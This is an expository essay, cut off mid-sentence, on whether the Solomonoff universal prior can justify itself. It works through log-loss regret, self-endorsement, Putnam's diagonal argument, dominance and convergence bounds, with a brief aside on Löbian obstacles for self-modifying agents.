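# Can the Solomonoff Universal Prior Justify Itself?

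## What it would take for a prior to justify itself

The Solomonoff universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data. It is attractive because it provably predicts every sequence nearly as well as any predictor that a computer program can carry out, with a shortfall bounded by a constant that depends on the predictor but not on the data. Some advocates have seen this as a solution to the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in 1739 when he asked what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

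That claim contradicts what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes as the "Bayesian establishment view", on which rationality requires coherent probabilities and a fixed way of revising them but does not constrain the choice of prior. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, and nothing justifies them absolutely. Similarly, according to the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Whether the universal prior is an exception depends on what would count as justifying a prior.

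### Predicting a sequence

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, say 1 for a day with rain and 0 for a dry one, and before each bit a reasoner must state a probability that it will be 1. The reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible sequences before seeing any data. Write P(x) for the probability that the data begin with the finite sequence x. The empty sequence gets probability 1, and the probability of x divides without remainder between its two continuations:

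P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x)

Having seen x, the reasoner predicts by conditioning, which means dividing the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of what has already happened:

P(1 | x) = P(x1) / P(x)

The division leaves no room for discretion, so the prior already determines what the reasoner will learn from any data. The uniform prior, for example, gives every sequence of n bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of another 1 is then still 1/2 after ten 1s in a row, or after a million, so a reasoner who starts from this prior never learns from the data. A reasoner who uses Laplace's rule, which also corresponds to a prior, conditions just as correctly and does learn. When s of the first n bits were 1s, the rule gives the next bit probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, which is 11/12 after ten 1s in a row.

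To compare predictors we need a score. Log loss charges a predictor minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, in bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a predictor that gave the outcome probability 0 loses infinitely much. Added up over a sequence, the charges collapse into one term, because the conditional probabilities multiply together to give the probability of the whole:

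total loss of P on x = −log₂ P(x)

Regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same sequence. The regret of P relative to Q is log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)), so it is below c bits exactly when P(x) is above 2⁻ᶜ times Q(x). On ten 1s, Laplace's rule loses 3.46 bits and the uniform prior loses 10, so Laplace's regret relative to the uniform prior is −6.54 bits. On the alternating sequence 0101010101, Laplace's rule loses 11.44 bits and the uniform prior again loses 10, so the regret is 1.44 bits.

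Some such reversal is unavoidable because the probabilities that any prior gives to the sequences of length n add up to 1. If P gives one sequence a higher probability than Q does, it must give another sequence of that length a lower one.

### Judging a prior

A reasoner who wants to call one prior better than another therefore has to decide how much each sequence matters, and those weights are themselves a prior. Past performance doesn't solve this problem. Laplace's rule did well on ten 1s, but concluding that it will keep doing well is an inductive inference, which the reasoner has to make with the prior it already has. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, compared this to choosing among consumer magazines that publish rankings of consumer magazines. A reader would already need to know which magazine to trust in order to use the rankings.

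Mathematicians seem better placed than someone reasoning from a prior. The rules of a sound proof system preserve truth, so anyone who accepts the axioms as true has a reason to accept every theorem, however long its proof. Conditioning preserves coherence, meaning that probabilities that add up correctly before the data still do afterward, but it doesn't preserve anything like accuracy. For example, a prior might give probability 0.01 to 1s forever and 0.99 to ten 1s followed by 0s forever. Both hypotheses predict the first ten 1s, so observing them leaves the odds unchanged, and the reasoner gives probability 0.99 to a 0 on the next step. If a 1 comes instead, the reasoner incurs a log loss of 6.64 bits despite having calculated everything correctly.

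Deduction is slightly less secure than this contrast suggests, since any argument that its rules preserve truth will use some of those rules. Huber (2017) argues in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* that deductive reasoning can justify induction relative to one end, while inductive reasoning can justify deduction relative to a different one. But a proof system at least has a property worth preserving, and it is hard to say what the corresponding property would be for a prior.

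Proof systems also face a limit that probabilistic ones may not. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough to do arithmetic. To justify itself, T should ideally prove, for each sentence φ, that if T proves φ then φ holds. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for the sentences φ that it proves anyway. (Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that T cannot prove its own consistency.) Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, met this obstacle when they modelled AI systems that approve the construction of successors much like themselves. Such a system generally cannot foresee everything its successor will do, just as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, Yudkowsky's example in *Vingean reflection*, decided to run it without knowing what it would play. Approval therefore has to rest on a general argument. An agent that reasons by proof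 would have to prove that whatever its successor concludes is true, and it cannot prove this about a successor with its own axioms. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They also sketch first theorems on which an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. They admit that their assumptions are strong, and one comes close to requiring that the agent know how good its next move will be before it knows what the move is.

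### Validation and vindication

Showing that a probabilistic reasoner can trust itself without contradiction doesn't show that it should. Herbert Feigl's *Validation and Vindication* (1952) distinguishes two meanings of justification. Validating a claim means showing, from principles one already accepts, that it is true or probably true. Vindicating a rule means showing that adopting it is a good means to some end. We can't validate our most basic principles, because we have no further principles to appeal to, but we can still try to vindicate them if we can state the end they should serve.

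Feigl used the distinction against philosophers who dismissed the problem of induction as a confusion. They held that asking for a justification of induction amounts to asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable. In *On the vindication of induction* (1961) he replied that "reasonable" is ambiguous. If it means "in accordance with inductive rules", the answer is trivially yes. But it is a separate, nontrivial question whether adopting those rules serves our purposes.

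Hans Reichenbach agreed with Hume that neither deduction nor induction can demonstrate that inductive inference works, but he still tried to justify using it. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he likened our position to that of a patient who will die without an operation, which may fail but is the only hope. His argument concerned the straight rule, which estimates the long-run frequency of 1s as m/n after seeing m 1s among n bits. If the observed frequency settles towards a limit as n grows, then by the definition of a limit the rule's estimates come as close to it as you like and stay there. If the observed frequency doesn't settle, there is no long-run frequency for any method to find, so the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

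But many other rules can claim the same. One adds 1,000/n to the frequency observed in n observations and caps the result at 1. Because 1,000/n shrinks to zero as n grows, this rule converges to the same limit, and Reichenbach's argument applies equally to it. Yet for the first thousand observations it puts the long-run frequency at 1 whatever the data are. Convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour over a finite number of observations, and nobody ever sees more than a finite number. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon thought the problem genuine and important but conceded that Reichenbach's arguments had failed to persuade most other philosophers. According to Kelly, in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, the vindication has almost no philosophical following left, although it inspired learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods succeed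 on which problems.

Sterkenburg keeps the structure of Reichenbach's argument but changes what it aims to show. We cannot rule out in advance that a given predictor will fail on the data, but we might still show that it does well whenever some predictor in a large class does well. Regret makes this precise. Suppose we can prove that a prior's regret relative to each rival in the class stays below a fixed number of bits on every sequence. The proof would not need to assume which sequences are likely, so it would not depend on the prior it is meant to justify. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, it would also apply to finite data. The universal prior has a guarantee of this form.

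### Why self-endorsement is free

An easier way to seek support for a prior is to evaluate it using its own probabilities. Lewis called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. When accuracy is measured by log loss, the corresponding property of a prior is self-endorsement. The expected loss under a prior P is the average loss over sequences, weighted by P's probabilities.

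Take sequences of n bits and let Q be any rival. P expects Q to lose the sum of −P(x) log₂ Q(x) over all x, and expects itself to lose the sum of −P(x) log₂ P(x). The difference is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is never negative. If Q gives probability 0 to a sequence that P thinks possible, the divergence is infinite. Otherwise, use the fact that the natural logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = Q(x)/P(x) and summing over the sequences to which P gives positive probability, we get

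−KL(P‖Q) · ln 2 = Σ P(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the P(x) add up to 1 and the Q(x) to no more than 1. So Q's expected performance, calculated using P, is no better than P's, and it is strictly worse if the two differ anywhere. The derivation works for any prior P.

For example, suppose P always gives the next bit probability 0.9 of being 1, and R always gives it 0.1. By P's probabilities, P's expected loss per step is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and R's is 0.9 × 3.322 + 0.1 × 0.152 = 3.005 bits. By R's probabilities, the two figures are swapped. After a hundred bits, ninety of them 1s, P has lost 46.9 bits and R has lost 300.5. But the bits are independent under R, so conditioning on them changes none of its predictions. By R's probabilities, the expected loss on the next step is still 0.469 bits for R and 3.005 for P, the same margin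 in R's favor as before the data arrived.

Whether P's own predictions have the lowest expected loss under P depends on how loss is measured. If the loss is 1 minus the probability given to the outcome, P, which gives a 1 probability 0.9, has an expected loss of 0.18 per step. Under P, a predictor that is always certain of a 1 has an expected loss of only 0.1, so a more extreme predictor does better. P does best by its own estimate under log loss because log loss is one of the scores designed so that reporting one's actual probabilities minimizes expected loss.

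Lewis measured accuracy by the squared error of estimated frequencies instead of log loss, and he got a different result. He considered Rudolf Carnap's λ-methods, which mix the observed sample with an imaginary one of size λ spread evenly over the possible kinds of thing. (With two kinds, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule, and the methods approach the uniform prior as λ grows without limit.) Lewis found that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given evidence, which seemed to offer a way of choosing a prior by its own standard. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is λ = 0, which assigns probability 1 to the next swan being white after a single white swan. Lewis refused to accept this method and suggested changing the accuracy measure, the class of methods, or both. Under log loss, every λ-method is immodest, including λ = 0, so immodesty can't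 be used to choose among them.

He had foreseen that possibility and said that immodesty "is too easy to come by". His example was a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". He still thought immodesty necessary. If you trust a method that estimates some rival to be more accurate, you ought to switch to the rival, so you can only keep trusting a method if it is immodest. That seems right, but self-endorsement can do little more than remove this reason to switch. The LessWrong post *Reflective Bayesianism* describes "my prior is best" as the easiest way for a Bayesian to endorse Bayesianism on reflection, and suspects that many people assume something similar about the Solomonoff prior. By the inequality, every Bayesian can say this about their own prior, including Bayesians who disagree about everything.

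A prior that justified itself in a sense worth having would need to pass three tests:

1. Does the prior endorse itself? Failure would be a reason to abandon it.
2. Does it have a guarantee that does not presuppose it, in the sense that someone who rejects its probabilities would still have to accept the proof?
3. Does that guarantee separate good priors from bad ones?

R passes the first test. Reichenbach's straight rule is a method of estimation, not a full prior. It has the kind of guarantee the second test requires, but it fails the third, as does the rule that ignores its first thousand observations.

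## 1963 to 1971: Putnam's impossibility argument and the universal prior

A bound on regret is more useful when it covers a wider class of competing methods, and an obvious class to aim for is all the prediction methods that a computer program can carry out. In 1963, between Solomonoff's preliminary report of 1960 and his full paper of 1964, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no method in that class can always predict nearly as well as each of the others.

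Putnam was arguing against Carnap, who had devised the λ-methods and also hoped to use logical analysis alone to define a "degree of confirmation", the probability that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam set out to show that no such definition could match what a reasonably good judge of evidence can do without one.

### A pattern that defeats the predictor

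Putnam's argument rests on two requirements, which Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out separately. The predictor should learn every computable pattern: if the data follow a pattern that some program can generate, the probability the predictor gives to the pattern's next bit should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The predictor should also be computable, or it would hardly count as a method. (Putnam's own version of the computability requirement was weaker and his proof more involved. Later authors usually give the short proof that follows.)

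Let P be any computable predictor. This program generates a pattern that P never learns:

1. Compute the probability P gives to the first bit being 1.
2. If that probability is 1/2 or more, write 0. Otherwise write 1. Either way, P gave the bit just written a probability of at most 1/2.
3. Show P the bits written so far, compute the probability it gives to the next bit being 1, and apply the rule in step 2 again. Repeat without end.

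The program can run because P is computable, so the sequence it writes is a computable pattern. P loses at least 1 bit on every step. A rival that runs the same program and puts probability 1 on its output loses nothing, so P's regret relative to that rival is at least n bits after n steps. (Strictly, a program can't always tell whether a computable number is exactly 1/2. It can approximate the number well enough to pick a bit with probability at most 0.51, and P then loses at least 0.97 bits per step.)

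The pattern that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Against Laplace's rule, the program writes 0101010101…, the alternating sequence on which the rule lost 11.44 bits in ten steps. Carnap's λ-methods only count how many 1s have occurred, so they treat 00001111 and 10101010 as the same evidence, and none of them can learn the alternating pattern.

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that observations were ordered, so the difficulty did not apply to them. For ordered data, he would require only that a method learn "laws of finite span", in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam's example of a pattern worth learning was that the prime-numbered positions, and only those, have a certain property. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it.

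Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span would be enough to avoid the theorem. A computable prior can learn all such laws by mixing predictors that use the last bit, the last two bits and so on, and the pattern it fails to learn will then have no finite span. But alternation has a span of one bit, so the λ-methods fail on ordered data even by Carnap's standard.

Putnam believed only definitions of degree of confirmation had this defect. He preferred the hypothetico-deductive method, which waits for scientists to propose hypotheses and accepts the first in line that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true pattern, the method will eventually accept it and keep it. However, the method gets its hypotheses from outside, and no program can generate a stream of proposals that includes all the computable patterns and nothing else. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked in 1994 why Carnap's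 methods should not get the same outside help. Sterkenburg makes the comparison exact by noting that for any computable pattern there is a computable prior that learns it, just as there is a computable stream of proposals that contains it. This part of Putnam's case therefore fails, and his theorem limits every method of prediction, probabilistic or not.

The conflict is worse in richer languages. Putnam wanted an inductive logic that could express all of empirical science, which plausibly includes arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies priors over sentences that combine arithmetic with empirical vocabulary. In a framework that Gaifman and Snir proposed in 1982, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. A formula of arithmetic that defined such a prior would also define arithmetical truth, which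 Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A program can approximate the values of the universal prior, but not those of these priors. Mercier and colleagues find a weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth, in which arithmetic can define some priors, but those still aren't computable.

### Widening the class

Solomonoff worked independently of Putnam and wanted much the same thing that Putnam had declared impossible, a method of prediction "at least as good as any other that may be proposed". Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four models and admitted in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". One of his proposals was a mixture. A mixture of priors assigns each sequence a weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual priors give it, where the weights are positive and add up to at most 1.

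There are only as many computable measures as there are programs, so we can number them and mix them all. The result is a well-defined prior that learns every computable pattern. Putnam's theorem implies that this prior isn't computable, as Solomonoff noted. The obstacle is that no program can list the computable measures. If one could, the mixture giving the i-th measure weight 2⁻ⁱ would be computable, contradicting the theorem.

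Computability theory had already met this obstacle with functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. A total function has a value for every input. Suppose a program could list all the total computable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

would also be total and computable. But g differs from f₁ at input 1, from f₂ at input 2, and so on, so it is missing from the list. The contradiction disappears if we also allow partial functions, which programs compute when they run forever on some inputs. A program can list all partial computable functions by listing all programs. The function g is then on the list, perhaps as f₇, and all that follows is that f₇ has no value at 7.

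Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the corresponding change for probabilities in a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation. He used monotone machines, which read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits that they cannot erase. If the input to such a machine T is a series of fair coin flips, ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x.

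For example, suppose T reads one bit. If the bit is 1, T writes 1s forever. If the bit is 0, T searches for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture about whole numbers and writes 0s forever if it finds one. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/2. If the conjecture is false, the output begins with 0 with probability 1/2. If the conjecture is true, T writes nothing after reading a 0, so the probabilities of the two possible first output bits add up to only 1/2. In general, ν is a semimeasure, which means that ν(x0) and ν(x1) may add up to less than ν(x).

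The semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate ν(x) from below. The program tries more and more inputs, running them for longer and longer. Whenever a new k-bit input produces an output beginning with x, the program adds 2⁻ᵏ to its estimate, skipping inputs that extend one it has already counted. In the example, the estimate for the sequence 0 starts at 0 and jumps to 1/2 if the search succeeds. Until the search succeeds, the procedure gives no indication of whether it will. Apart from a technicality about the empty sequence, the monotone machines yield exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

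If the values for sequences of n bits had to add up to 1, the weaker notion of computability would admit no new measures. A program could raise its estimates until their total passed 0.99, and each estimate would then be within 0.01 of the true value. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore always computable. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) explains that this is why Levin's class had to include semimeasures.

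Since a program can list the monotone machines, it can also list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. A mixture of all of them, with weights that a program can approximate from below, is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. So this class, unlike the class of computable measures, has a universal member: for each member there is a positive constant such that the universal one is at least that constant times the member on every sequence. The program that defeated P cannot be used against the universal member in the same way, because step 2 requires deciding whether a probability reaches 1/2, and approximation from below may never settle that. The escape is only partial, because each of the universal prior's predictions is a ratio of two values that can be approximated from below, and a different diagonal argument shows that these predictions are not even lower semicomputable.

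Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a class with a universal member, and the history supports this view. A semimeasure's missing probability might instead represent the chance that the data stop, but he objects that if bit sequences can encode any prediction problem, they can also encode the end of the data.

### Two definitions of the universal prior

A universal monotone machine U begins by reading a code that identifies some monotone machine Tᵢ, then treats the rest of its input exactly as Tᵢ would. The codes are self-delimiting, meaning that U can tell where a code ends without a separate marker. The universal prior M gives a sequence x the probability that U, fed fair coin flips, writes an output beginning with x:

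M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over the inputs p that make U's output begin with x, excluding any input that extends a shorter one that also does. If there were only two such inputs, 3 and 5 bits long, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156.

We can group these inputs by the code they start with. If the code for Tᵢ is kᵢ bits long, the coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−kᵢ). The remaining flips drive Tᵢ, whose output begins with x with probability νᵢ(x). Therefore

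M(x) = Σ 2^(−kᵢ) νᵢ(x)

where the sum now runs over all the monotone machines. So M is a mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

Mathematicians had long known that the random-program definition and the mixture definition agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they yield exactly the same class of priors, again setting aside the empty sequence. To turn a mixture into a machine, they write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and give its semimeasure one code for each power. A weight of 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, for instance, becomes a 2-bit code and a 3-bit code. A theorem about codes guarantees that enough self-delimiting codes of the right lengths exist. The machine that reads these codes is universal, and its prior equals the original mixture. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing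 the weights of a mixture, with as much freedom as a Bayesian has in choosing a prior.

### Dominance

Let μ be any computable measure, or more generally any member of the class, and let w(μ) be its weight in M. Every term in the mixture is at least 0, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

M(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x) for every sequence x

This property is dominance, and the inequality is its entire proof. Taking logarithms gives the bound on regret:

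log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(μ)

If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on U, then w(μ) is at least 2^(−K(μ)), so M's regret relative to μ never exceeds K(μ) bits. This bound holds for sequences of any length and from any source, including a source that no program can simulate. The proof does not depend on which sequences are likely, so the guarantee does not presuppose M, as the second test for a prior that justifies itself requires.

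The same proof works for small mixtures, where we can follow the arithmetic. Give weight 1/2 to a fair coin, 1/4 to "always 1", and 1/4 to the alternating sequence 0101…. Suppose the data are all 1s. The first bit eliminates alternation, and the mixture then moves towards "always 1":

| 1s seen so far | Current weight of "always 1" | Probability given to another 1 | Regret so far against "always 1", in bits |
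|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1.415 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 1.678 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 1.913 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.997 |

After ten 1s, the mixture assigns the data a probability of (1/2)(1/1,024) + 1/4, or 0.2505. "Always 1" assigns them probability 1, so the regret is −log₂ 0.2505, or 1.997 bits. The regret will stay below the cap of −log₂ (1/4), or 2 bits, however many 1s follow.

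If the eleventh bit is a 0 instead, the mixture loses 10.003 bits on that step, bringing its total loss to 12 bits. The fair coin has lost 11, so the mixture's regret against it is 1 bit, exactly the maximum that a weight of 1/2 allows. "Always 1" now has infinite loss. The guarantee doesn't limit the mixture's total loss, but it ensures that no component is ever far ahead.

This mixture is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it. The mixture gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first bit, so the program writes a 0. The mixture then gives a 1 probability 3/4, so the program writes another 0. This breaks the alternating pattern and leaves only the coin, which gives each bit probability 1/2, so the program writes 0s forever. The mixture keeps losing 1 bit per step, while a predictor that always predicts 0 with certainty loses nothing. Adding "always 0" to the mixture would fix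 this case, but the enlarged mixture would still be computable, so the construction would find another pattern that defeats it. A mixture that includes every such pattern therefore cannot be computable.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Many presentations connect M's success with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. M gives more probability to sequences that short programs can produce, and it predicts well, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to good predictions. In a standard textbook, Li and Vitányi claim to show that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for predictors of Solomonoff's type.

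The proof of dominance, however, doesn't depend on simplicity, because it requires only that each weight be positive. In the small mixture, we could have given 1/2 to alternation and 1/4 to the coin without asking which is simpler. The caps would have changed to 1 bit against alternation and 2 bits against the coin, but the proof would have been the same.

Program length determines the size of the cap. Infinitely many positive weights can add up to at most 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, so any such mixture must favor some hypotheses heavily over most others. But this constraint doesn't determine which hypotheses to favor. Someone who liked convoluted hypotheses could put a few of them at the head of the list, and by the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some universal machine would give those hypotheses the shortest codes. Calling them simple because their codes are short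 would only mean that they have large weights.

The link with short programs also depends on using a fair coin. In 2017, Sterkenburg extended the equivalence theorem to other random inputs, including flips of a biased coin. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, an input of ten 1s has probability 0.349, while the much shorter input 00 has probability 0.01. With suitable universal machines, biased flips yield the same class of priors as fair flips. The same prior can therefore appear as a preference for short programs on one machine and for programs with many 1s on another.

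The weight that a prior gives to a hypothesis can depend on how we write the prior down. Lang gives an example in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. Let ν be the even mixture of ν₀ and ν₁. Mixing ν, ν₀ and ν₁ with weights of 1/3 each gives the same probabilities as mixing only ν₀ and ν₁ with weights of 1/2, yet ν has weight 1/3 in the first description and doesn't appear in the second. Lang also points out that a hypothesis can get a large weight from a huge number of long codes, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a short code.

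Lang still argues that if we assume only that our world is the output of a random program, then worlds with short descriptions are more probable, and Occam's razor follows. But this assumption also requires a particular machine and fair coin flips, and Lang concedes that the dependence on the machine feels unnatural. In Feigl's terms, the argument would validate the razor from a premise about how worlds come to exist, which the regret bound does not require.

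Sterkenburg uses the equivalence theorem to rewrite the argument for Occam's razor. On the mixture definition, the "preference for simplicity" is the assumption that the source of the data is lower semicomputable, and the claim that M predicts well means that it is reliable when this assumption holds. The argument therefore reflects a general fact about Bayesian mixtures rather than a discovery about simplicity, since such mixtures do well when the truth is among the hypotheses they mix.

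His positive point, restated in his 2026 chapter, is that the guarantee comes from dominance, which does not depend on how we describe the prior. An example from Wood and colleagues shows that a prior can have dominance even if no universal machine produces it from random programs. They halve a universal prior's probability for every sequence of two or more bits and give each one-bit sequence probability exactly 1/2. The new prior gives every sequence at least half its old probability, so it still dominates the whole class, and its regret exceeds the original's by at most 1 bit. But no universal machine can produce it, because some programs on any such machine write nothing. The probabilities of the two possible first bits therefore add up to less than 1 on the machine, but to exactly 1 in the new prior.

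## 1978 to 2011: What the guarantee promises and what its constants hide

Dominance limits how far M can fall behind a rival, but it doesn't guarantee that M's probabilities approach the right ones. In 1978 Solomonoff proved this convergence for data from a computable source, one where a computable measure μ gives the true chance of each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) claims that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, and much of its argument rests on this theorem and related results.

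### From dominance to convergence

At any step, let p be μ's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let q be M's. The theorem says that the squared errors (p − q)², added up over all steps and averaged over the sequences that μ might produce, come to at most

K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

The proof has three steps:

1. By dominance, log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) for every sequence x. The average of this quantity over sequences, weighted by μ, is therefore also at most K(μ). In natural logarithms, the cap is K(μ) · ln 2.
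2. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of conditional probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per bit. Given the bits so far, the expected value of the next term is p ln (p/q) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/r), where r is M's probability for a 0. Because M is a semimeasure, r may be smaller than 1 − q. Replacing r with 1 − q can only lower the value, and it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one with bias p and one with bias q.
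3. This divergence is at least 2(p − q)². To check, hold p fixed and subtract 2(p − q)² from the divergence. The difference is 0 at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterward, so it never drops below 0.

The expected sum of squared errors is thus at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, which is the theorem. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. An infinite series of squared errors can have a finite sum only if the errors shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to μ's with probability 1 under μ. The bound also limits how often M can be badly wrong. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 34,700.

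Wood and colleagues point out that the proof uses only the dominance property of M. Their altered prior, which no universal machine can produce, therefore converges too.

Convergence also extends to predictions about the whole future. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, if a computable source never produces a raven that isn't black, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1 as observations accumulate. By contrast, after n 1s in a row, Laplace's rule gives probability (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) that the next N bits will also be 1s. This shrinks to 0 as N grows, so even after a million 1s, the rule gives probability 0 to every later bit being a 1.

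A simpler argument works if the source produces a single computable sequence with certainty, such as the binary digits of π. By dominance, M's probability for the first n bits never falls below 2^(−K(μ)). That probability is the product of the probabilities M gave to each bit, and every factor of 1/2 or less at least halves it. More than K(μ) halvings would push it below 2^(−K(μ)), so M gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most K(μ) times. Rathmanner and Hutter give a related bound on the sum, over all bits, of 1 minus the probability M gave the true bit. Because 1 − t ≤ −ln t for t between 0 and 1, this sum is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 693 when K(μ) is 1,000.

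People often use predictions to make decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and the losses from those decisions have nothing to do with logarithms. In 2001 Marcus Hutter proved bounds for such losses, and a simple version follows from the theorem. Suppose each decision brings a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next bit, and compare a person who minimizes expected loss using M with one who does so using μ. By M's probabilities, the first person's choice is at least as good as the second's. Any expected excess loss must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and it is at most |p − q| + |(1 − p) − r| per step. The cap on squared errors then limits the expected total excess over n steps to √(2n · K(μ) · ln 2). With K(μ) at 1,000 and a million steps, that is about 37,000, or 0.037 per decision. (Hutter's own bounds grow with the loss of the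 person using μ instead of with n, so they are tighter when that loss is small.) The argument assumes that the decisions don't affect the data.

### Where the two guarantees come apart

The convergence theorem requires a computable source, while the regret bound holds on every sequence. Putnam's construction, applied to M, always chooses the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. No program can generate the resulting sequence, so only the regret bound applies. After a million steps M has lost at least a million bits, so any computable predictor with a 1,000-bit program must have lost at least 999,000.

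Between these extremes are sources that are incomputable but still learnable, such as a coin whose chance of landing 1 is an incomputable number θ. No computable measure matches this coin exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But Laplace's rule, which is computable, still predicts it well. All sequences of n flips with the same number of 1s are equally likely, so if there are C of them, each has probability at most 1/C. Laplace's rule gives each of them probability 1/((n + 1)C), so its regret relative to the coin is at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits after a million flips. Because Laplace's rule is computable, M's regret after a million flips is at most about 20 bits plus the length of a program for the rule. Rathmanner and Hutter generalize this result, showing that if any computable predictor does well in an incomputable environment, M does too.

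This result makes the convergence theorem's assumption less worrying, because someone who doubts that nature is computable can still accept that M will exploit any regularity that a program can. The size of the constants is still a concern.

### How large the constants are

No program can compute K(μ) for every μ, but any program for μ gives a valid cap, even if a shorter one exists. However, a reasoner has to know μ to tell what the cap is, and one who knew a program for μ would have no need of M.

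K(μ) may also exceed the amount of data we will ever see. Suppose K(μ) is a billion bits and we observe a million. The theorem caps the sum of squared errors at about 347 million, but a million squared errors can't add up to more than a million, so the bound would hold even if M were as wrong as possible on every bit.

The theorem also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Rathmanner and Hutter describe convergence on a deterministic source as rapid, in the sense that M's shortfall is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The exceptions could still include every step that anyone observes. If a source produced 1s for a trillion steps and then switched to a complicated pattern, M would predict the 1s almost perfectly and make most of its errors after the switch.

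For a source that produces only 1s, Rathmanner and Hutter describe how M's predictions change over time. After n 1s, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n. This is because "n 1s, then a 0" has a program only slightly longer than K(n). A million is easier to describe than 982,093, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may look absurd. They reply that both probabilities are tiny, and that a reasoner who has lost count of the observations would average over the possible counts, which would smooth out the differences.

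They also give a bound that improves as data come in. Suppose the source repeats one image over and over, and the shortest program for the image is a million bits long. The original cap allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After a single copy has arrived, a short program can describe the rest of the data by referring back to the copy, and the bound on future errors depends on the length of that program. In general, this bound is

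(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant

where x is the n bits seen so far and K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that may consult x. (The bound applies to a slightly different measure of error, the Hellinger distance.) The improvement is real, but it depends on the past containing information about the future. If the source is about to change into something unrelated, K(μ | x) is nearly as large as K(μ), and no amount of past data reveals whether this is so. The added constant depends on the universal machine.

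### Choosing the machine after the data

K(μ) itself is relative to a universal machine, and the usual defense is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine V can run the programs of any other universal machine U after a fixed prefix. If the prefix is c bits long, then for every μ and every sequence x,

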